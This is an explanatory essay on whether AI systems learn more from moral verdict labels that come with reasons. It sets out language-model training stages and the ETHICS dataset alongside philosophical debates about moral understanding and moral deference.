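# Moral verdicts alone or verdicts with reasons: what each can teach an AI system

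## What is a moral verdict label, and what changes when a reason is attached?

A moral verdict label is a judgement, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", that an annotator (a person or a model) attaches to a described case so that an AI system can learn from it. Developers use these labels, among other material, to teach language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) what people count as right and wrong. Many labels are verdict-only, meaning they come with no reason. Sometimes the annotator adds a rationale, which is a reason for the verdict on that one case. Some developers also train on principles, which are general moral statements meant to cover many cases, often with arguments for them. Whether the reasons change what a system learns is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

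### How a language model learns, and where moral judgements come in

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it, mostly from web pages, with some from books, code and academic papers. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was high and large if it was low. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the penalty as a measure of the model's "surprise". This stage needs no human labels because the text already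 contains the correct next token.

Pretraining text already contains moral judgements, many of them with reasons. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), people describe a quarrel they were in and strangers judge it. A commenter writes YTA if the poster behaved badly or NTA if not, and usually explains why. For *Morality in The Mundane* (2022), researchers scraped about 351,000 posts from the forum and 10.3 million top-level comments on them. A model pretrained on a large share of the public web has probably been trained on many judgements like these. If a developer later trains it on verdicts alone, some of what it does with them may come from reasons contained in its pretraining data.

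Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given an instruction, it may just write more text in the same vein. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning usually keeps the same penalty as pretraining, but the text now consists of demonstrations, which pair a request with the kind of response developers want. According to Barolo, the early instruction-following model InstructGPT was fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, while modern developers often use millions, some of them machine-made. A demonstration can carry a moral judgement without stating one, for instance when the response declines a request to write a fake job reference. A labelled case can be used in the same way, with the case as the prompt and the word "wrong" as the continuation the model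 should learn to produce.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators look at two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. If $r_A$ is the score of the response the annotator preferred and $r_B$ the score of the other, the standard penalty is

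$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With equal scores the penalty is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.13 if the preferred response is two points ahead, and rises to about 2.13 if it is two points behind. Only the gap between the scores matters. The annotator may have preferred A because B was cruel, or because B was dull, and the formula is the same either way. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.)

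An annotator who picks an honest answer over a flattering one gives a moral verdict without a reason. In 2023, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* described this as the older way models got their values. Contractors compared pairs of responses, and the values followed implicitly from their choices. Anthropic still uses comparisons, and its system card for the 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. The company also states there that it aimed post-training (everything after pretraining) at the values in Claude's constitution. A constitution, or model spec, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, sometimes with reasons.

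A written document can enter training in several ways. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told Lawfare that some of the training teaches the model what the document contains. She said that in supervised training, the model can also generate relevant conversations and then reason about them with the full text in its context. Developers can also train a model on documents about its intended values during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Anthropic has trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution that resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than demonstrations.

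### One broken promise in three formats

Suppose Ann promised to drive a friend to the airport and did not come. In one version she was watching a film. In another she had stopped to help at a car crash. As verdict-only labels, the two versions look like this:

- Ann promised to drive a friend to the airport. She did not come, because she was watching a film. → *wrong*
- Ann promised to drive a friend to the airport. She did not come, because she stopped to help at a crash. → *not wrong*

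The two labels are answers to a yes-or-no question, so they carry at most two bits of information. Because the texts differ only in the final clause, a learner can work out that something in that clause decides the matter, but not what. Perhaps emergencies excuse a broken promise, or helping anybody with anything does, or being out of the house does. All of these rules fit both labels. If Ann missed the airport run because a neighbour wanted help choosing curtains, she would be wrong under the emergency rule but excused under the helping rule, and the two labels give no grounds for choosing between them. They also leave out how wrong she was, and whether she still owes her friend a phone call in the crash version.

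With rationales, the same data might read:

- …because she was watching a film. → *wrong: her friend was counting on her, and a film can wait.*
- …because she stopped to help at a crash. → *not wrong: someone could have been badly hurt, and that matters more than a missed flight.*

Here the annotator has picked out the features that count, and the curtains now look like a weak excuse. But the annotator hasn't said how bad the injury must be, or whether a sprained ankle would be enough if the friend was flying out to see a dying parent. A rationale covers its own case, and the learner has to work out how it applies to others.

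There is also a less obvious gap, in the arithmetic of training. Write $x$ for the case, $v$ for the verdict (taken here as a single token) and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the tokens of the reason that follows it. Fine-tuning on the whole example minimises

$$-\log p(v \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid x, v, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

A verdict-only label provides only the first term. The rationale adds the sum, which measures how well the model predicts the annotator's words given the verdict. Nothing in the formula makes the verdict depend on the reason, so a model could in principle learn to predict each separately. If training on reasons improves verdicts on new cases, it must be because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks. Putting the reason before the verdict changes the last step to $-\log p(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n)$, which trains the model to predict the verdict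 from both the case and the reason. Even then, it may learn to ignore the reason if the case alone is enough to predict the label.

The third format drops Ann altogether:

> People should keep their promises unless doing so would leave someone in serious danger. Others make plans around those promises, and a promise is useless if the person who made it will break it whenever something more pleasant turns up. But hardly anyone who has been promised a lift would want the driver to keep that promise if it meant leaving an injured stranger by the road.

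The first sentence states the principle and the rest justifies it. Together they apply to the curtains and to many other cases that no annotator has written down. They don't give a verdict on any particular case, so the learner has to recognise for itself that a crash counts as serious danger and a film does not.

The justification can change the verdict. Suppose the friend had texted the night before that the flight was cancelled. Read literally, the principle would still require Ann to go to the airport, since nobody is in danger. But according to the justification, promises matter because people plan around them. Nobody is planning around this one any more, so Ann can watch her film.

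In the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues try to explain any rule they want the model to follow. They think that good judgement plus a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than "unexplained constraints". For example, they consider a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They fear that a model that learned to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might come to treat covering itself as more important than helping. This is a hypothesis about training, and the document offers no measurements to support it.

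### ETHICS, a dataset of bare verdicts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that illustrates the verdict-only format. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense items, crowd workers wrote one first-person scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Ann's case would read "I promised to drive my friend to the airport, but I stayed in and watched a film", with the label "wrong". The opposite label means only "not clearly wrong", so it applies both to stopping at a crash and to eating a sandwich.

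Part of the section on duties is even closer to the airport case. Workers wrote a request and then several excuses for not complying. One request is "Could you walk my dog now?", and the excuses include that the dog is sick and that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The model has to mark each excuse as reasonable or unreasonable. The excuse is part of the case, and the label is still a bare verdict on it. Nobody explains why the dog's sickness is a reasonable excuse and the neighbours' habits are not. These items are easy to mistake for data with reasons because an excuse is itself a kind of reason.

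Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they had more workers relabel the examples and discarded those with low agreement. They also assumed that the text of a scenario contains everything relevant. "I broke into a building" is therefore labeled wrong, even though, as they point out, a firefighter might have to do so. A rationale would have stated the assumption that there was no emergency and no permission, which the label alone leaves out.

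The roughly 11,000 longer commonsense items came from Reddit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) identifies the forum as AITA, where commenters explain their verdicts at length. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and stored the story and the verdict but not the commenters' explanations.

The models of the time did poorly. On the duties section, where a model scored only if it got every item in a related group right, the best one managed 64.1% on the ordinary test and 37.2% on a harder version, against 6.3% for random guessing. In one scenario, changing a woman's name from Lauren to Ruth moved a model's probability that the narrator was clearly in the wrong from 55% to 46%. No annotator had told the model that names don't matter, but no annotator would think to put that in a rationale either. These models were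 small by present standards, and their scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues also meant the dataset to measure moral knowledge and thought it too small to instil any. The format is still in use. For *JETHICS* (2025), crowd workers wrote nearly 78,000 labelled examples in Japanese, covering the same five areas.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Someone who knows that Ann did wrong by staying in with her film has moral knowledge. Moral understanding also requires grasping why it was wrong, and philosophers usually take it to include the ability to judge similar new cases. A person can have moral knowledge without moral understanding through deference, which means holding a verdict only because somebody else gave it.

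A verdict-only label gives the annotator's conclusion without the basis for it, so it seems to teach a model only to defer. Askell and colleagues want their model to avoid clearly unethical acts because it has internalised good values, "and not merely because Anthropic has approved of this behavior". But a learner that compares many thousands of verdicts may find a pattern that no single label contains. If it has seen enough broken promises to get the curtains and the cancelled flight right without help, it may have grasped what promises are for, or it may just have become very good at predicting what annotators would say. This leaves open whether verdicts alone can teach more than deference.

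## What does understanding why an act is wrong add to knowing that it is?

Someone can know why Ann did wrong and still not understand it. Suppose Ben hears from a reliable friend that Ann was wrong to stay in with her film, because somebody was counting on her. Ben can now repeat the verdict and the reason, but he may have no idea what to say about the neighbour's curtains, or about the flight that the airline cancelled the night before. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks he lacks a set of abilities, while her critics think he just doesn't know enough yet.

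### Hills's six abilities

Hills set out her account in the article "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). To understand why a moral claim is true, in her view, a person has to grasp the reasons for it, and grasping them means having certain abilities. She writes *p* for the claim, *q* for the reason why it is true, and *p′* and *q′* for a similar but not identical pair. Here *p* is that Ann was wrong to stay in, and *q* is that her friend was counting on her and the film could wait. The curtains can serve as the similar case. If Ben understands why *p*, he accepts *p*, accepts *q* as the reason for it, and can do six things:

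1. *Follow someone else's explanation of why p.* The friend says that people make plans around promises, and Ben sees what that has to do with Ann.
2. *Explain why p in his own words.* Ben says that Ann left somebody standing on the kerb with a suitcase for the sake of something she could have watched the next day.
3. *Draw p from q.* Nobody gives Ben a verdict. He learns only that the friend was counting on Ann and that the film could wait, and he concludes that she was probably wrong to stay in.
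4. *Draw p′ from q′.* He learns that on another occasion Ann stayed to help with the curtains, which could also have waited, and he concludes that this was wrong too.
5. *Supply q, given p.* Someone tells Ben that Ann did wrong and adds a dozen facts about the evening. He picks out the friend who was counting on her, and ignores the rain and the quality of the film.
6. *Supply q′, given p′.* On hearing that Ann was wrong to help with the curtains, Ben says that curtains can wait and a flight can't. He doesn't say that it is wrong to help neighbours.

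Explaining a verdict is a different ability from supplying the reason for it. Someone explaining a verdict puts a reason they already have into their own words, but someone given only the verdict has to find the reason themselves. Verdict-only labels give a learner no direct practice in either ability.

Hills thinks that each of the six abilities is necessary and suspects that together they are enough, provided that *p* is true and *q* is the reason why. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015) she adds that a person needs them "to at least some extent", so Ben can understand a little or a lot. He can also be wrong about whether he understands.

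In Hills's example, Mary, who has thought about vegetarianism for years, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If that is true and Eleanor believes it, she knows that eating meat is wrong and knows why. But she can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers keep in better conditions. Hills concludes that someone can know why an act is wrong without understanding why.

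Hills also thinks that a person can understand without knowing. In her example, a school receives a batch of wildly inaccurate history books, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. The pupil reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. In Hills's view, the pupil was too lucky to know this, but she understands why he was evil, because she can infer the verdict from the deaths and could reason the same way in similar cases. If Hills is right about both examples, a person can have either knowledge or understanding without the other.

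### Is understanding worth the trouble?

Ben might reply that he has the right answer about Ann and a reliable friend to call when he needs another answer. Hills gives four reasons for wanting more than that.

One benefit is reliability. Hills points out that understanding lets a person judge correctly in new circumstances. But a good adviser can also help with this, and following one is sometimes more reliable. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter sincerely opposes sexism but spots only the crudest cases. The women around him are good at spotting it, and Jones thinks he should take their word. He would be less reliable if he used his own judgement. Understanding is useful when the adviser is absent or wrong. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to keep giving what they took to be electric shocks to a screaming victim,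 and 65% went all the way to 450 volts. On a reading that Hills borrows from Sabini and Silver, they treated the experimenter as the person who knew what was acceptable in a laboratory. She suggests that they also grasped from the screams that it was wrong, and that this is why so many hesitated and protested. Psychologists dispute what the participants were thinking, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the danger of deference than as evidence about understanding.

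Understanding also lets people justify themselves to others. Ann's friend deserves a better apology than "someone I trust tells me I shouldn't have done that". This seems valuable, but the value comes from giving the explanation. Eleanor could satisfy a casual questioner by repeating Mary's sentence, and a clever person could offer a fine justification that had nothing to do with why she acted. Cullity argues in *Stupid Goodness* that one part of morality encourages people to be articulate while another accepts that they may not be. If so, Ann can owe her friend an explanation, but it doesn't follow that anyone who can't explain an act has failed to understand it.

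Understanding why an act is wrong may also matter to character. Suppose a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself, and you follow the advice of a priest whom you rightly respect. Hills grants that you and the priest may both know what is right. But only the priest has responded to the reasons, and Hills thinks a virtuous person responds to moral reasons in her judgements as well as in her feelings and actions. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts this connection between understanding and virtue but denies that it gives anyone cause to disregard reliable advice. Hills mostly agrees. She observes that a temperate person would stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgement may do better to take advice. *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) goes further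 and argues that depending on testimony doesn't conflict with the ideal of virtue at all.

The philosopher Robert Howell has a rival explanation of what is wrong with the person who relies on the priest. He thinks virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that fit together, and that a verdict taken from somebody else may be disconnected from the rest. Hills replies that a verdict somebody reached by "just seeing" that it was right may be equally disconnected, and that one taken from somebody else can become part of the person's outlook later.

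Hills's remaining reason, which is the hardest to assess, concerns acting for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one from duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does so only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes the act right, so in her view it lacks full moral worth. The philosopher Julia Markovits objects that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word has a good reason to take it and acts on that reason. Hills replies that Markovits then can't explain what the doctor has that the patient lacks. The doctor has more expertise, but it doesn't follow that the patient, or the obedient shopkeeper, deserves less credit. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that an act has moral worth if it comes from the right motivation and moral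 knowledge. The shopkeeper could have both even if he learned what was right from someone else. Hills's argument will therefore persuade mainly those who already think that credit depends on responding directly to the reasons that make an act right.

### Sliwa's alternative

Paulina Sliwa is also the main critic of the idea that understanding is a separate state from knowledge. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular achievements of it, much as one might distinguish colour vision from seeing that this apple is red. She argues that the capacity is the ability to acquire moral knowledge when one has the relevant evidence, and that understanding in a particular case is knowing enough about why the act is right or wrong.

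How much someone must know to count as understanding depends on the company. Sliwa can claim to understand why smoking causes lung cancer at a dinner party, but she would hesitate at a convention of lung specialists. She measures knowledge by the possibilities a person can tell apart. Mary knows that farming can be cruel because the stalls are crowded, the diet is wrong, the farmer takes the young away or the animals die in terror, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow, so she needs more knowledge to answer the question about fish. Ben also needs more knowledge. He may not know whether Ann's promise mattered because her friend had planned around it or because promises are sacred. Once he knows it was the planning, he can see that the cancelled flight releases her from the promise.

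Sliwa can accept that people who understand tend to have the abilities on Hills's list, since people who know more can do more. She also allows that enough testimony can sometimes pass understanding on, which Hills mostly denies. But she denies that the lucky pupil understands. The pupil is like someone who looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is an apple in front of her. Her belief is true, because an apple is hidden inside the box, but she hasn't seen an apple, even though she used her eyesight. Similarly, the pupil has used her capacity for moral understanding without coming to understand.

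Ordinary speech also supports Sliwa on this point. "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Hills says it is merely unusual. Sliwa replies that a sentence about the queen's hat of pickles is unusual too, but nobody finds it incoherent. She cites work by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people are more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge to someone who is right by luck. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, likewise treats grasping as a way of knowing. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the pupil. They could still be wrong about Eleanor, because understanding could require something in addition to knowledge.

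Sliwa also charges that Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. Her first example is Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and who does the right thing in any situation because she responds to the features that matter. If someone asks Julie why, she shrugs and says that it's just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. She may also be poor at judging abstract scenarios. Sliwa still thinks that Julie has deep moral understanding. Her second example is George Orwell's account of watching a hanging in Burma, where he saw the prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle and realised what it meant to destroy a healthy man. Orwell didn't reason his way to this, and Sliwa doubts that the experience made him any better at moral argument, but it is natural to say that he understood something new.

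Hills's best reply is that when Julie shrugs and says "It would be unkind not to help", she is giving an explanation, and a correct one. Since Hills requires each ability only to some extent, a short explanation may be enough. Sliwa also imagines a friend who asks Julie how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie's questions draw the friend's attention to things he had overlooked. Someone who knows which questions to ask has surely picked out the reasons, even if she never lists them. Suppose that Julie couldn't do even this. She gets every verdict right, but no consideration ever strikes her as more relevant than another. Then she might just have a reliable knack, and it is no longer obvious that she understands anything.

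This reply preserves the idea that understanding involves having the reasons, but it requires a person to put very little into words, which concedes much of what Sliwa wanted.

### Two hard cases

Huckleberry Finn is the usual example of a good person who can't explain himself. In Mark Twain's novel he helps Jim, whom Miss Watson holds as a slave, to escape, even though he believes that this is wrong. He differs from Julie, who has few words for her verdict, because his verdict is mistaken. On Hills's account, he doesn't understand why helping Jim is right, because nobody can understand why an act is right while judging that it is wrong. Sliwa's account doesn't obviously help him either. If he doesn't know that he should help Jim, he hasn't achieved understanding of it, and he meets her condition for moral worth only if he somehow knows it after all.

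*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* offers a way to say that Huck does get something right. He can appreciate Jim's situation as a moral reason by feeling its force, without believing that it is one. His other conduct could help show whether he does. He might hand over the next fugitive if he helped Jim only out of fondness. But if he would help a stranger in the same trouble, his conduct carries over to similar cases as Hills wants judgements to, even though his stated verdicts never do.

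The opposite case is a fluent explainer who misjudges new cases. In a footnote, Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason superbly about fairness and equality but don't see the gender inequality around them. Hills requires correct verdicts on similar cases as well as good explanations, but such a philosopher could pass all six of her tests if somebody else picked out the relevant facts for him. This is because the ability on her list is to draw the verdict *from the information that q′*. If a colleague tells him that the department gives its women twice the administrative work, he may condemn this at once and explain exactly what is wrong with it, even though he never noticed it himself.

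Sliwa's account applies to this failure more directly, since she asks whether a person can get moral knowledge from the evidence in front of him, and the philosopher had the evidence every day. Hills could answer, consistently with what she says about virtue, that he has the abilities but isn't exercising them, and that a virtuous person would exercise them. But then the six abilities describe someone who reasons well once the facts are sorted, and sorting them is a further skill. Another fluent explainer might hear the relevant facts and still get the case wrong. He can explain perfectly why Ann shouldn't have stayed in with a film, but he sees nothing wrong with the curtains even after being told that they could have waited. On both accounts he understands less than his explanations suggest.

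### What exactly does a person understand?

Hills and Sliwa agree that moral understanding means understanding why a moral claim is true. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that this leaves out something central. His main example is a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raising its price. The manager agrees that this would be wrong, can explain why in his own words, and can judge slightly different cases correctly. But he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it. He concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and he raises the price.

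Dishaw believes that the manager's thinking is at fault as well as his motives, contrary to the obvious response that he understands perfectly well and just doesn't care. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but can't resist the profit. The ruthless manager never reaches that conclusion. Unlike some other philosophers, Dishaw doesn't take cases like this to show that understanding includes motivation.

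One could also object that the manager can't really understand why the price rise is wrong if he doesn't grasp what wrongness is. Dishaw replies with the example of Noor, who thinks a man is a bachelor if he is unmarried or hasn't spoken to his wife for more than a month. Noor is confused about what a bachelor is, but she can still understand why her irascible, unmarried brother is one.

The argument depends on "what should I do?" remaining an open question after someone has reached a moral verdict. Dishaw says that this "should" isn't a moral one. Readers who think that judging an act wrong includes judging that one shouldn't do it will deny that the manager has made the moral judgement.

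Dishaw's other argument doesn't need that assumption. A journalist is about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying; otherwise she will have to lie. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie, but suppose she ought to tell them. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't. She also can't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. But she plainly understands a good deal about her situation. Her colleague Xavier faces the same choice and gives his family's worry no weight, perhaps because he is too excited about the trip to think of it.

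A defender of the usual picture can say that the journalist at least partly understands why lying is wrong, even if her overall judgment is mistaken. Dishaw answers with a version of Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the French resistance and staying with his grieving mother. The student thinks he'd be a bad son if he left and dishonourable if he stayed. Suppose that he is too hard on himself and both thoughts are false, and that his final decision is wrong too. He still appreciates the considerations that matter, which are his mother's need and his compatriots' sacrifices. Dishaw concludes that a person in such cases understands how a consideration bears on what to do. He offers this as an addition to the usual picture and doesn't deny that people also understand why acts are wrong.

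Verdict-only labels can therefore be a poor guide to how well someone understands a situation. If Xavier tells his family everything because their worry never occurred to him, he does the right thing. An annotator recording only verdicts would mark him right and the journalist wrong, though she understands the situation better than he does. The problem should be worst in close cases, where a thoughtful person can easily reach the wrong verdict. In clear cases like Ann's film, someone who sees what matters will usually get the verdict right.

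### What each account asks of a learner

None of these accounts mentions biology, but each requires more than correct output. Hills's learner has to judge that the act is wrong and accept the reason, and Sliwa's has to know it, which for her means being in a mental state that can guide action. Dishaw's has to regard the consideration as something that matters. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), a doctoral thesis that Hills co-supervised, argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but that the systems of the time had no mental states and lacked moral understanding. If they had no mental states, they would have failed on all three accounts, however well they answered questions about Ann.

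Apart from that dispute, the accounts differ over what a learner must be able to do. For Hills, it would have to explain the film and the curtains as well as judge them, so a system that could only output "wrong" or "not wrong" would fall short even if it never made a mistake. Sliwa could accept a learner that gave no explanations, as long as it reached its verdicts by responding to the morally relevant features. She would want to give it the whole evening, including the rain, the film and the friend on the kerb, and see whether it found what mattered. The learner also couldn't rely on good advisers alone, because Sliwa thinks that telling a reliable moral adviser from an unreliable one already takes some moral competence.

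Julie's example is less reassuring for machines than it seems, because she does well in situations she is actually in but may be poor at judging abstract ones. A language model that learns from labelled cases meets only descriptions, and somebody has already decided what to include in them. Dishaw's account would add a check on how a learner acts. A learner might explain perfectly why Ann should have gone to the airport, but if it managed her diary and gave her promise no weight when the neighbour rang about the curtains, its understanding would be incomplete.

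## Is learning from bare verdicts a form of deference?

Ben took a friend's word that Ann was wrong to stay in with her film. A model that learns from the label "wrong" seems to be in the same position, except that it doesn't get a reason. Whether this counts against the model depends on what is wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Why moral deference seems odd

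Suppose Ben asks a friend whether the airport bus runs on Sundays. She says yes, and he goes to catch it. He also asks her whether it is wrong to fly on holiday, given the effect on the climate. She says yes again, and he cancels his trip without another thought. Hardly anyone would object to Ben taking her word about the bus, but many people are uneasy about him taking her word about the flight, even if she is equally reliable on both subjects.

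Hills uses the term pure moral testimony for a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons. Someone who trusts such a claim defers, which means that they both form and maintain their own judgement on the basis of another person's. Deferring in this way seems odd, and the philosopher Sarah McGrath calls that oddity a "datum", something a theory has to accommodate. It is especially puzzling for moral realists, who think there are moral facts much as there are facts of geography. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and asking those people should be no stranger than asking for directions.

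It is also puzzling because knowledge is usually worth having, and Ben can apparently get some by asking. Hills observes that anyone who denied that there is any moral knowledge to pass on should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas the complaint about Ben is that he should have made up his own mind. Some moral knowledge may be a skill, like swimming, which nobody learns from a description, but "be kind, not patronising" can pass from one person to another like any other advice. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, also holds that testimony can provide moral knowledge.

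Perhaps the difficulty is finding someone to trust, since nobody accredits moral experts. McGrath raises this problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that deferring about morality is suspicious in the same way as deferring to an equal on any subject. Hills replies that general doubts about people's moral judgement apply just as much to one's own. They would give Ben reason to be less sure about flying, but no reason to prefer his own opinion. The friend he trusts also only needs to be right about flying, not about everything.

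Other philosophers accept that Ben has gained knowledge but fault him for using it. Robert Hopkins thinks a person has no right to a moral belief unless they are aware of the reasons for it. Hills thinks Ben lacks moral understanding, which a friend can't usually pass on in a sentence because people acquire the abilities involved by practising.

### The case for deferring

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that morality requires people, other things being equal, to keep their risk of doing wrong as low as they can. If an expert is more likely to be right than you are, following your own judgement raises that risk. Deferring can then be admirable, and is sometimes a duty.

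An example from *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) supports this point. Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class, and they insist that they are only teasing. Susan can't tell whether it is bullying and worries that she isn't a reliable judge of her own friends, so she asks someone else. If she insisted on working it out alone and got it wrong, the new girl would suffer for it, which seems a lot to risk for Susan's intellectual independence.

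Sliwa argues from cases like this that there is no general problem with moral testimony. People ask for moral advice all the time, either because they suspect themselves of bias or because someone else is better at drawing the relevant distinction. Hills had tried to separate advice, which a person scrutinises and uses to guide her own thinking, from testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa thinks this separation fails for both advice and testimony. Susan would be unwise to reflect further on the advice, because her bias could creep back in. And testimony is one piece of evidence to be weighed against the rest, so nobody should simply believe even a trusted doctor who prescribes a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

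Some cases of deference do look bad, and Sliwa has explanations for them. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is alarming that he needs to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor gives up meat on a friend's word, though thoughtful people disagree about the question and a different friend might have told her the opposite. It would be just as foolish for the owner of a disputed Monet to decide whether it was authentic by asking only one of the experts who disagree. Or perhaps Eleanor is a self-conscious teenager who wants to fit in and is really asking what her friends think. In that case, according to Sliwa, she isn't asking for moral advice at all.

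Hills accepts that these factors explain some of the oddity and leaves open whether they explain all of it. They help explain why Ben's question about flying seems odd, since that question is also controversial. But even in Susan's case, where asking is clearly right, it would be better if she could see for herself that the pranks were cruel. Robert Howell allows for this in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014). In his view, people should perhaps almost always defer when finding out for themselves would be very burdensome, but deference could still be second best if it would have been better to get the same knowledge without it.

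If Ben has no idea whether flying is wrong, he loses no understanding by taking his friend's word, and knowing the answer may help him find the reasons. The argument from understanding therefore supports looking beyond testimony, but not rejecting it. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva defends a moderate pessimism about moral testimony but rejects all the major explanations for that pessimism, including the one from understanding.

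Calling a model deferential is therefore a milder criticism than it sounds. On Enoch's reasoning, a learner with poor moral judgement should follow people with better judgement, and a developer might be content with a model that did so. But the model would do badly when nobody had supplied a verdict, or when the people it followed were wrong.

### The argument that a model can only defer

The case against learning from verdicts can be put as an argument with three premises:

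1. A verdict-only label is testimony that an act is wrong.
2. Testimony of this kind gives at most the knowledge that the act is wrong.
3. The model has no other source of moral information.
4. So the model can only defer.

The first premise uses the word "testimony" loosely. Ben's friend told him something, but crowd workers aren't addressing the model. A worker who marks Ann's case "wrong" is filling in a form for a company, and one who compares two responses may only be clicking on the better one. The model also doesn't take a worker's word the way Ben takes his friend's. Ben believes his friend because he thinks she is reliable, whereas the training program makes the label more probable whoever wrote it.

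A single label has limited influence on a model, so learning from bare verdicts is less like blind trust than it might look. If one worker marks Ann's film "not wrong" and thousands of similar cases point the other way, that label will usually shift the parameters only a little, and the model will follow the general pattern (unless it sees the exception so often that it memorises it). In this respect the model resembles Sliwa's patient, who weighs the doctor's advice against everything else he knows about cyanide. Unlike the model, the patient can also consider whether the doctor is unreliable, for example because he is drunk.

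On Hills's definition, deference requires that another person's judgement both forms and *sustains* one's own. A defender could say that the annotator's judgement forms the model's even if it isn't testimony, but this leaves open whether it also sustains it. If Ben finds out that his friend was joking, he will presumably drop his opinion of Ann. A trained model is no longer in contact with its annotators, and its verdict on Ann depends on its parameters. The way it learned that verdict doesn't settle whether the verdict would change if the model found out that the annotators had changed their minds.

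The second premise is plausible for one label, and may even credit the label with too much. A single verdict on a disputed question, like one expert's opinion of the Monet, isn't enough for knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem in ETHICS by discarding cases on which workers disagreed, but this also left out the hard ones.

But a learner who defers on each label may still learn from many of them how to judge new cases herself. Sliwa compares learning to apply a moral concept with learning to read X-rays. A trainee has to see a great many before she can tell a harmless white blotch from a sign of disease, and she does well to ask her supervisor about the doubtful ones. Even if the supervisor answers only "disease" or "no disease", and the trainee takes each answer on trust, she may in time be able to read an X-ray that her supervisor has never seen. In the same way, someone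 who relies on a friend to tell her whether her emails are rude may start to notice the rudeness herself.

The X-ray trainee is an analogy, not a finding about how people learn. Real trainees have help beyond the verdicts, because supervisors point to things on the X-ray and trainees already know what lungs are for. How much verdicts could teach without such help is partly a mathematical question. But the argument requires that no number of verdicts can teach more than the verdicts themselves, and the X-ray trainee makes that hard to believe.

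The third premise is false of a language model, because pretraining text is full of moral reasons, from arguments about farming to the comments on AITA, though it might be true of a small program that learned only from labelled cases. Semler discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave language models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate the considerations on each side, as in a psychological test of moral development. GPT-4 scored at about the level of graduate students. Semler warns that the training data may have included examples of the kind of reasoning that scores well, so the result doesn't show that the model took any consideration as a reason. This is a fair point about understanding, but it depends on the models having had moral reasons in their training data, contrary to the third premise.

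The defender can still reply that those reasons also came from other people, so the model merely defers to more people. But that makes the conclusion less interesting, since most people also got most of their moral reasons from others.

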